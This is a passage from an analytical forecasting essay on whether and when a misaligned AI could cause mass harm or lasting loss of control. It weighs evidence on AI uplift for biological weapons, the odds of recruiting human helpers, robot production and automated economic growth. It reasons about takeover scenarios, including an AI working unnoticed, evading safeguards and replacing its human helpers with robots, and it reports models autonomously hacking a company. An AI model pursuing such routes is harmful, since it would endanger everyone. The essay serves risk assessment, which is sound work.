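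There is some evidence for both. Each group rated YouTube as its most helpful resource, which suggests that people needed to watch someone do the work. But SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, said in Hindustan Times's *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". The results for different tasks also point to bad advice. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of the people without AI succeeded. AI users had much more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.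 Bad advice seems to have been a large part of the problem, and developers can fix it faster than people can learn manual skills.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real project, since participants had a working laboratory and a stocked inventory and never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous process. But it also understated what an AI could do. After four hours of training, participants decided for themselves what to ask, and 40% of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. A misaligned AI would run the project itself and could hire professionals. METR notes that the trial addressed only the danger from novices, and that equivalent trials with experts would be much harder to run.

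### What developers report about newer models

Newer tests that involve no laboratory work show large gains. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The review suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. On a test of virology troubleshooting described by Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The models working alone may have scored higher than novices with AI partly because they were better models, but the gap also suggests that novices fail to use much of a model's ability, and that less of it might be lost if the AI directed the work.

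Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic calls this a conservative judgement and says it is hard to be fully confident either way. It judged that the model had not reached its higher threshold, which covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Reviewers found calculations in the model's work that were wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. Much the same weakness hurt the beginners in the laboratory trial a year earlier.

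Anthropic reached the same verdict on the higher threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. The system card describes an exercise in which expert teams used the model to write research plans. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no plan to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but is not convinced that such testing would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

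Another developer, Reflection, reached a more reassuring conclusion from weaker evidence. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan a hypothetical laboratory project using either Beam or a rival model. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help. Everyone in the trial used an AI, so the trial is better suited to comparing Beam with the rival model than to comparing either with the internet. Reflection acknowledges that the trial could not measure laboratory skill or access to materials, and it has begun trials in real laboratories.

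All these assessments focus mainly on what a malicious person could do with the model. Anthropic sells the general version of its newest model with strong biology safeguards, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Someone forecasting human misuse should count those safeguards as an obstacle, but someone forecasting harm from misaligned AI should count them only if they would still work against a model trying to get around them.

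### How much to discount

An AI cannot produce cooperation, physical access or skilled hands just by thinking. Forecasters have to decide how much the need for each lowers the chance of success, and this varies with the means of causing harm. Laboratory work depends on all three, while an attack on computer systems may need no hands. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI's models autonomously hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. That makes access to poorly defended computers look easy, though operators can often disconnect a machine or run it by hand.

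If a forecaster gives one serious attempt at a project that needs laboratory work a 50% chance that enough people cooperate without exposing it, a 30% chance that they then get the equipment and materials, and a 10% chance that they then do the work successfully, the attempt has a 1.5% chance of success. Assuming that knowledge is enough amounts to setting all three figures to 100%. The people who predicted the laboratory trial's results made a milder version of this mistake when they expected about five times as many AI users to finish as did. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that a societal-scale bioweapon incident was possible within the next year. Anyone who thinks such an incident is likely that soon must believe that all three figures are already high for somebody.

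The opposite mistake is to treat the hands-on figure as zero, or as fixed at what beginners achieved with the models of 2025. If better guidance or more skilled helpers raised it from 10% to 40%, the chance of success in the example would rise to 6% per attempt. With one independent attempt a year, the chance of at least one success in ten years would rise from 14% to 46%. Real attempts would not be independent, because a failure might alert the authorities, while an AI that was good at persuading people would probably also find it easier to get materials.

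Poor skill can also delay success without preventing it. If a job has ten steps and a worker gets each one right 80% of the time, the worker has an 11% chance of completing all ten on the first try. With one retry at each step, that rises to 66%. An AI that can work unnoticed for a year therefore has much better odds than one that has to finish in three weeks. Ruth's three weeks could be reasonable for mass harm through systems that the AI can already reach by computer, but is far too short for most plans that depend on teaching strangers a craft.

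Even a generous estimate of human help does not cover everything an AI would need to cause extinction, because the helpers would be among the victims. Unless the AI had first gained lasting control, it would need machines that could replace them.

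## Estimating how many capable robots there could be

To replace its human helpers, an AI would need a great many robots that can do most manual work. The number it could have by a given date depends on how fast factories can build robots and how much work each robot does. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined the first factor by asking how long production would take to catch up with demand if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks and buyers wanted as many as they could get.

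### From current output to 2030

The estimate starts from how many robots factories made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

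If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Epoch AI does not trust that trend because it began with a few hundred machines and most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Their purchases are weak evidence of demand for robots to do practical work. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable because customers already use them for inspection and security.

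To estimate how much a surge in demand would speed up production growth, Epoch AI looked mainly at wars. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it, so the annual multiplier rose by a factor of about 2.2. For Soviet tanks, it rose by a factor of about 1.4. The most comparable cases fell between these two figures.

Epoch AI assumes that by the end of 2027 factories will be making 200,000 humanoids a year and output will be doubling every nine months, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. If the surge comes then, multiplying that 2.5 by 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year. After three years, output would be between 9 million and 34 million a year, which Epoch AI gives as roughly 10 million to 30 million.

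That range ignores what could delay a factory, so Epoch AI also estimated what building and running the factories would require. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Those numbers are modest for a large industrial country. The main drawback is delay, because much of 2028 would be spent building factories instead of making robots.

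Parts are a tighter limit. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but precision reducers are scarce. Each major joint needs one of these gear sets to turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million reducers a year of the type used in load-bearing joints, and the basic humanoid in Epoch AI's parts list needs six. If all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year. Epoch AI expects reducer output to quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and thinks a demand shock could raise it 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year. More dexterous hands would lower these figures, since their dozens of small motors could triple the number of reducers per robot.

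Considering both factories and parts, Epoch AI judges 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030. It finds 5 million to 10 million plausible if reducer production expands aggressively. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and probably robots with simple hands.

These figures are annual production rates, which are easy to confuse with the number of robots in existence. If output climbed smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 7 million a year at the end of 2030, factories would have built fewer than 6 million humanoids in those three years. If output then stayed at 7 million a year, the total would not reach 30 million until 2034. A target of 30 million robots would be in line with Cotra and Lee's guess at the number of people that today's AI needs.

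### What the estimate leaves out

Epoch AI's estimate assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and it mostly leaves out robots that help build more robots. Both choices make the estimate too low for a world with capable AI. Robots building robots would matter least in the first couple of years, when there are few of them, and their long-run effect depends on how fast an automated economy could grow. Better management could help from the start, for instance by redesigning a robot to use whichever parts are plentiful.

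Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes a more aggressive forecast in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He thinks that if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today, robot production would rise to tens of millions within a few years. He expects investors to outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction workers. His forecast includes robots of all shapes, so Epoch AI's ceiling for humanoids doesn't contradict it. Factories without enough reducers to build legs could still build arms on wheels.

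Market forecasts that assume no sudden leap are much lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) projects shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Bank of America's analysts expect 1.2 million, according to a Reuters investigation in SigmaLive's *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*.

### How many robots factories made in 2026

Estimates of how many humanoid robots makers shipped in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports 19,100 from one research firm, more than 22,000 from another, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. IDC found nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). The head of another Chinese industry body gives a figure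 of more than 40,000 for China alone in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026).

Because these counts differ so much, a forecaster who wants a growth rate should take every figure from the same source. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure for 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) forecast more than 50,000 for 2026, and its latest count, reported in Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas*, had already passed 38,000 by the end of September. Growth from 16,000 to 50,000 in a year means doubling about every seven months, a little slower than the trend Epoch AI distrusted. Comparing Counterpoint's 16,000 with the 100,000 robots that a Chinese official expects the country to build in 2026 would give a doubling time of four and a half months, but most of the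 difference would come from switching sources.

Output can double very quickly when it starts from a small number. The Chinese company PrimeBOT doubled its total output from 5,000 to 10,000 robots in fourteen days, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. If that pace continued, it would have made more than 600 billion robots a year later. The six-month doubling is a milder case, in which an industry is filling its first orders. It can't continue past the reducer limit unless reducer output grows just as fast.

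Much of the current demand also comes from governments. Reuters found that public bodies in China spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. It also found that factories could make far more robots than customers wanted. Many founders and investors expect a shake-out to begin in late 2026 or 2027, which could slow growth. But spare capacity would shorten the physical delay if robots suddenly became useful. One new plant in Beijing, which makes hardware for several robot brands, went from planning to production in four months with help from the city, faster than Epoch AI assumed. Its planned output is 10,000 robots a year at first and 500,000 a year by 2030.

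Forecasters also think a deliberate push to build more robots is likely. The expert forecaster exmateriae posted a question on the prediction site Metaculus, as part of a series with Epoch AI, about whether any organisation or state will launch before 2031 a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing. In early December the estimate was 80%, though only 31 people had taken part.

### Whether bodies or brains hold robots back

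This scaling up requires robots that are worth buying in huge numbers, so when it could begin also depends on whether Cotra or Lee is right about robots' brains and bodies. If Lee is right about the bodies, engineers would first have to develop better ones, which would delay the start of the years of scaling up.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is the best-known sceptic about robot hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that the money investors are spending on training will not make today's humanoids dexterous. His main reason is that companies train robots largely on video of people working, which doesn't record what the hand feels. People rely on touch more than they notice. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* gives the example of reaching into a full gym bag and finding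 one shirt without looking.

Getting better data is slow. In The Robot Report, the roboticist Ken Goldberg says that simulated practice has taught robots to do backflips but doesn't seem to work for useful manual tasks. The alternative is to have people steer robots through those tasks, which yields one hour of data per hour of work, and he thinks robots may need 100,000 years of it. An analyst quoted by Reuters gives a lower estimate of 100 million hours. The industry has about 500,000, and the analyst says neither money nor volume can close the gap quickly.

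That seems too pessimistic, even on its own numbers. If one steered robot yields 2,000 hours of data a year, about 50,000 robots could supply the missing hours in a year, roughly the number of humanoids Counterpoint expects makers to ship in 2026. Data quality is a harder problem. According to Reuters, an experienced trainer at a training centre in Liuzhou, China, may need 50 attempts to get one usable movement from a robot, and a novice may need 300.

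Binder thinks hardware is not the bottleneck, and his best evidence comes from remotely controlled machines. Operators have handled radioactive material with mechanical manipulators since the late 1940s, and they have also built structures underwater with submersibles and performed surgery through robotic instruments. They did skilled work through these machines, so the hardware must have been good enough. Binder adds that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. He also points to current AI systems that fold laundry and assemble boxes with simple grippers. Factories could remove much of the need for dexterity by attaching tools directly to robots' arms instead of giving them hands.

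This is good evidence that some machines can do skilled work without human-like hands, but weaker evidence about cheap humanoids, because remote surgery uses specialised instruments and someone with a hook has the rest of a human body to work with. The Liuzhou centre applied much the same test to mass-produced humanoids. People steered them with headsets and handheld controllers, and the robots were still slow and awkward. Clumsy controls or a strict standard for a "usable" movement may explain part of this, but if the robots lacked only intelligence, human operators should have been able to make them perform better. However, the industry executives and researchers Reuters interviewed mostly blamed the software and called the Chinese hardware world-beating.

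Brooks and Binder also consider different situations. Brooks judges what current training methods can do with current robots. Binder assumes an AI that can already do every remote job, including learning new skills as it goes, and argues that it would cope with crude equipment. Both could be right, in which case few useful humanoids would exist when capable AI arrived, but production would grow rapidly from a low base soon afterwards. Brooks expects plenty of humanoids within fifteen years, though he thinks they won't look like people or today's models.

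### What robots could do by late 2026

The newest evidence supports Binder's view of the hardware but doesn't settle the question of reliability. The best robot hands are now at least as dexterous as a human hand, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think*, published in December 2026. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* describes a new hand with touch sensors over its whole surface. Its maker, a spin-off of the robot company AgiBot, has made over 15,000 dexterous hands. Hands with touch sensors could record the touch data that Brooks says is missing, but someone still has to collect it.

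General-purpose AI models have also begun to control robots without special training. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for the physical world, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm and given video from the robot's viewpoint. Binder predicts this kind of transfer from thinking to handling. But a painting can tolerate errors of a few millimetres, and a scientist told Reuters that robots' remaining difficulties are in the last centimetre or even the last millimetre.

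Robots can work precisely in narrow jobs. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that eight AgiBot robots load and unload material in a factory to within a millimetre. The same robots might struggle at another workstation, since current models often fail when the lighting, the angle or the object changes.

Doing a job once is also much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. The Chinese company Galbot has robots in pharmacies in more than two dozen cities, where they fetch medicines with a gripper and a suction cup. Each item takes about a minute, and the company reports a success rate above 95%, with most failures in grasping. At 95%, a robot that made 480 picks in an eight-hour shift would fail 24 times. In a pharmacy, a pharmacist is nearby to correct these failures, but in a mine without people, another robot would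 have to do it.

Opinions differ widely on how soon robots will overcome this. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics lab Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had an estimate of August 2030, and the estimate for general-purpose robots building a small house unaided is August 2032. Fewer than twenty people answered each question, so neither date is strong evidence by itself, but they do suggest that the end of 2027 could be early for Epoch AI's demand shock. If the shock came in 2030 instead, the same three years of scaling up would end in 2033.

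### From robots shipped to work done

About 18% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, or some 3,900, went into manufacturing and warehousing, according to Counterpoint. Entertainment and performance took 34%, research and data collection 27%, and services such as guiding visitors 19%. ITHome's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) quotes Counterpoint's associate director as saying that factory and warehouse use is still at the proof-of-concept stage, with clearer growth likely in the first half of 2027.

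The robots are also slow. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that the manufacturer UBTech puts its Walker S2 at 30% to 50% of a human worker's productivity and aims for 80% by 2027. A staff member at Liuzhou put it at 20% for simple tasks, but thought the robots might catch up with people in two or three years. Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, although better batteries or quick swaps could let them work longer days than people.

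A forecaster can turn a number of robots into an equivalent number of human workers:

equivalent workers = robots × share working × speed relative to a person × (hours per day ÷ 8)

The share working excludes broken robots, so it reflects Lee's worry about repairs. If 90% of 6 million humanoids are working, at 80% of human speed for 20 hours a day, they do the work of about 11 million people. If half are working, at 30% of human speed for 8 hours a day, they replace only 900,000. The gap between those results is larger than the gap between Epoch AI's clearly achievable and plausible production rates, so how good the robots are can matter more than how many the factories build.

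Counting only humanoids misses most existing robots. Five million industrial robots work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). At the Chinese company Xiaomi's electric-car plant, machines do 91% of the assembly, and the body workshop alone has more than 700 industrial robots. The carmaker Geely, which tested humanoids, told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles still handle all the key tasks on its active assembly line. Binder expects an automated economy to run mainly on robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on wheels.

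Counting every machine would be just as misleading. Most fixed arms repeat one programmed movement, and tens of millions of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Better control could let the arms do more, but it would not let them walk to a broken power line.

Which robots to count depends on the outcome being forecast. An AI that had to maintain its own power stations would need robot arms, vehicles and robots that can climb into hard-to-reach places. An AI trying to defeat human resistance might rely more on drones, which are much quicker to build. Ukrainian manufacturers went from artisan workshops to making more than 2 million small attack drones a year without an existing traditional factory industry, and Epoch AI considers 100 million to 200 million drones of all kinds a year achievable by the end of 2030 after a demand shock. Armies are also already buying ground robots, and Metaculus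 estimates a 25% chance that Russian or Ukrainian forces will deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in a single year before 2031. A forecaster who assumes an AI would need humanoid robots could therefore put the date of lasting loss of control too late, even with a sound estimate of when robots could replace every worker.

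## Estimating how fast an automated economy could grow

The robot estimates for 2030 mostly leave out robots that help to build more robots. If machines could do every job involved in making machines, from digging ore to wiring power plants, factories would no longer run short of workers, and each year's output could go into producing more the next year. The speed of this industrial explosion matters most in forecasts where an AI needs a lot of new equipment, either to defeat people or to do without them, and hardly matters in forecasts like Ruth's, where the AI uses only what already exists.

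### Dividing what factories are worth by what they make

The simplest estimates come from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who call it a rough research note. They expect growth to begin with AI directing human workers, watching them through phone cameras and advising them as they work. Robots and other machines would then take over the manual work and build more of themselves. Eventually, nanoscale machines would build almost anything that physics allows.

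Davidson and Hadshar think AI could raise output about tenfold just by directing people's work. They multiply a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office staff moving into manual jobs. This estimate looks too high because tenfold output would also require far more ore, electricity and machine time. Only about a third of the productivity gap between strong and weak American plants seems to come from things AI could improve, such as management.

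For the robot factories, Forethought compares what today's factories are worth with what they produce. In 2022 American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value, meaning the value of its output minus the cost of materials and other purchases. Dividing capital by value added gives just over two years for factories to produce their own worth in new equipment. (Forethought prints both figures in billions instead of trillions, but the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) lists value added as $2.67 trillion. The error doesn't affect the ratio.) This calculation assumes output stays constant. If each new factory began producing at once, growth would compound and the doubling time would be about 17 months.

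Davidson and Hadshar adjust their estimated doubling time from two years to about one. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the ratio ignores labour costs. But automated factories could run all night, and Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. A bigger weakness is that the ratio covers only manufacturing. Factories also need mines and power plants, and power plants need far more capital per dollar of output than factories do.

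As a check, they calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months.

But the number of robots could not double that fast, because today's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory. If owners normally spread that cost over ten years, and robots had to double in one year, the factory cost included in each robot's price would rise tenfold. A five-month doubling would also require builders to put up factories in weeks instead of a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems become manageable at a doubling time of around two years. They therefore raise their estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about one because AI would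 replace costly human engineers and managers.

They rightly put less weight on this method. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, but in his model the whole economy takes about a year to double, because robots are a cheap part of an economy that also needs steel mills and power stations. Forethought's own summaries of the initial doubling time range from "on the order of a year" to "a few years", which suggests how rough the estimate is.

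### Learning curves and living things

Growth would speed up if machines became cheaper to make. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time production doubles, a pattern known as a learning curve. If the cost of robots and the equipment used to make them halved, the same effort would produce twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Across the whole economy, halving costs has taken about three doublings of production. Chemicals have taken between one and ten doublings, while computer chips, an outlier, took only a fifth of a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

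If output first doubles in a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of output, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. Output is then 512 times as large after five and a quarter years, instead of the nine years it would take at a constant growth rate. The same expansion would take about two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling of output, and seven years if it doubled after every five. This acceleration requires everything the economy needs to get cheaper, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of factory or infrastructure with a worse learning curve could hold back the rest.

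Davidson and Hadshar estimate where the acceleration might end by looking at how fast organisms multiply, and they take a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to serve as a model for machines that can build all other machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while an industrial system has to build the sources of its own inputs, including mines and an energy supply.

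They also extend the learning curves until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, enough to power 100 trillion of them. Depending on the curve, the doubling time falls to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the exercise mainly shows that learning curves stop being informative at some point before production has grown a billionfold.

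### Counting the whole supply chain

Binder uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to avoid looking at factories in isolation. One entry might show how much electricity aluminium smelters buy, and another how much aluminium aircraft makers buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

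Binder takes the American tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, which cover about 400 industries. He adds data on the equipment and buildings each industry holds, and replaces every worker with robots and computer chips. He then calculates the Von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. The equation is:

(I − A − D)x = gKx

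Here x lists how much each industry produces in a year. For each unit of an industry's output, A gives the inputs it uses up, D the worn-out equipment it has to replace, and K the capital it needs to have installed. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains after the industries have supplied one another and replaced worn-out equipment. The right side is the new capital they need if all of them are to grow at the rate g. At the maximum rate, the whole surplus goes into expansion, so the two sides are equal.

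A hypothetical economy with two industries, machines and energy, shows how this works. Making one unit of machines uses up 0.2 units of energy, and making one unit of energy uses up 0.1 units of machines. The machine industry needs 0.5 units of installed machines for each unit it produces per year, and the energy industry needs 2 units. The installed machines do not wear out.

For each unit of machines, the economy has to make 0.2 units of energy, which uses up 0.02 units of machines. That leaves 0.98 units for expansion. The machines already installed come to 0.5 in the machine industry and 0.4 in the energy industry (0.2 × 2), or 0.9 in total. So:

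g = 0.98 ÷ 0.9 = 1.09 a year

The doubling time is 0.693 divided by g, which is 7.6 months. If the energy industry needed 4 units of installed machines instead of 2, the total would be 1.3, g would fall to 0.75, and doubling would take 11 months. An estimate based on the machine industry alone would miss the effect of the energy industry. The machine industry needs only half a unit of machines to produce one unit each year, so by itself it seems able to double in about four months.

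### What the American tables imply

With real data, most versions of the calculation give a doubling time of roughly one or two years.

| Assumptions | g per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, current factory hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
| 2017 methods, longer hours that factories could sustain in an emergency (central case) | 0.788 | 11 months |
| Central case with costlier mining and energy, and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
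| The same, with some output going to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |
| Methods chosen to suit cheap robot labour | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 months |

Today's economy grows much more slowly, mainly because extra factories would have no one to work in them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. According to Binder, tables for other advanced economies give similar maximum growth rates. He also writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference, but in his detailed figures it lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to just over two years at current factory hours.

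The last row of the table assumes that production methods are chosen again to suit cheap labour and scarce capital. Mines and factories would not need offices, payroll departments or vehicles with cabs. They could also use less durable equipment, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last thirty years would be a negligible part of industry for most of its life.

Some old production methods would also become attractive again. American manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery, which raises output per worker but ties up more capital. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment might suit a robot economy better than a modern mill with five workers and a lot of equipment. The maximum growth rate implied by America's production methods has fallen by more than half since 1947. These gains are less certain than the central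 case because designers would have to combine methods that nobody has used together.

### Getting from today's economy to the fastest one

The Von Neumann rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and houses and too few machine-tool makers, so Binder modelled the transition separately and found that electricity generation would double about four years after full automation, and again about two years later. Machinery and metals could double within months because they start small, but electricity generation takes longer because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment.

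An automated sector could start with a small share of the economy. In a simplified version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into automated industry, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. The size of the early investment makes a limited difference because the sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output. A small country, or an AI that controlled a few large companies, might therefore catch up with a much larger economy that did not automate. But it would have to buy equipment from outside in the early years, and other governments might notice and refuse to sell.

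A recent boom in American factory construction gives some idea of how quickly building can speed up with human workers when money is available. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026) shows that spending on factory buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, doubling about every two years. Some of that rise came from higher prices, and spending slipped to $219 billion in 2025. The boom also lasted only three years and involved one kind of building, whereas an industrial explosion would require mines, power plants and machine makers to expand together for much longer.

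The physical delay depends more on the transition than on the eventual doubling time. If a forecaster thinks an AI needs four times today's energy supply, Binder's figures imply a delay of about six years after full automation, most of it before growth nears its maximum. An AI that needs only enough robots to run existing industry does not have to wait for the energy supply to double. Binder expects tens of millions of robots to be at work within a few years, when the economy would still not be much larger than today's.

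### The energy limit and what it implies for nanotechnology

The American tables cannot show how fast an economy could grow with much better technology. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder therefore uses energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. If all its energy went into making more panels, the number of panels could double in about seven days at best. An economy that ran on these panels could not keep growing faster than that, even if nothing else limited its growth.

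Present technology falls far short of this. An automated economy that built today's kind of solar power would take about 1.6 years to recover the energy used to build the panels, and the whole economy would double in about 17 months, compared with seven months on fossil fuels. But most of the material in a modern panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a panel to last one year, with two very thin light-absorbing layers inside a plastic film like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. With batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the energy payback time falls to about ten days.

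The factories that make the panels also take energy and time to build. Binder included them, along with delays in moving materials, and found that the shortest possible doubling time for the energy supply was between ten days and a month. This is not a forecast, since it relies on materials that no one yet makes at scale and allows for decades of engineering progress. Other industries might grow more slowly than energy. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains.

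Nanoscale machines, if they are possible, would not escape these limits just by being small. Machines that stored solar power overnight and sent it across a country would still need batteries and cables, whose chemistry would keep the doubling time at weeks. If the machines instead used sunlight where it fell, Binder cannot rule out doubling every several days. For an economy as a whole, nanotechnology might therefore be only a few times faster than the best large machines. Forecasters who expect it to rebuild world industry within hours have to explain where the energy would come from, since solar panels produce nothing at night. The limit is much less reassuring about small quantities, because a few grams of machines running on existing fuel would not have to build an energy supply.

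### Chip plants and construction delays

Advanced chips may be the most plausible bottleneck, because chip plants are slow to build and depend on a few suppliers of highly specialised machines. Binder replies that robots and chips together make up only a small fraction of an automated economy's output, so the economy could afford to build far more plants than it needed at first. Many machines could also use older types of chip that are easier to make. This reply addresses the cost of expanding chip production better than the time it would take. Even a tiny industry can hold up all the others if it can't expand fast enough, and Binder has not studied chip production in as much detail as solar power.

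The growth estimate also depends on how much computing power an AI worker needs. Binder's central estimate is that one $425,000 server could replace about 130 people, which is roughly $3,300 of computing equipment per worker. This figure depends on the computing power of a human brain, for which plausible estimates span a factor of ten thousand. If AI workers needed a hundred times more computing power than he assumes, each would require about $330,000 of equipment, far more than a robot body costs. Chip-making would then be one of the largest industries in the automated economy.

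Construction delays slow growth because equipment sits idle while the rest of the economy expands. In the two-industry example, a six-month delay between making a machine and using it lengthens the doubling time from 7.6 months to about 11, and a one-year delay lengthens it to about 14. Delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. With a one-year delay, doubling the machines' productivity shortens the doubling time only from about 14 months to about 9. A forecaster who assumes large productivity gains therefore also has to assume faster construction. Construction can be sped up to a point; Tesla, for example, built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days.

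### Raw materials and customers

Mineral shortages would probably not stop the economy from doubling several times. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost have little effect on the economy as a whole. Copper is one of the harder cases. Mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and an economy ten times as large might need more than three times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Aluminium, which is abundant, could replace copper in many electrical products. Oil is scarcer, and Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

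There is a lot of unmet demand for physical goods, which weakens another objection, that growth would run out of customers because people only want so many cars. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Governments in an arms race might want even more. Consumption also takes resources away from growth, but if people consumed half of all output, production would still double every 20 months. A misaligned AI that controlled industry would not need customers, and it might consume very little.

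### Tasks that robots cannot do

Some jobs may still need people for years after robots can do the rest. Binder argues that this would limit growth less than it seems. If people were still needed for one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He expects someone to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

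The arithmetic is right if workers can move and learn the job. It fails if only a few thousand experienced chip engineers can do the missing task, since millions of former drivers and clerks could not replace them quickly. The workers Lee expects to remain at mines and telephone poles all over the world would be easier to train than chip engineers.

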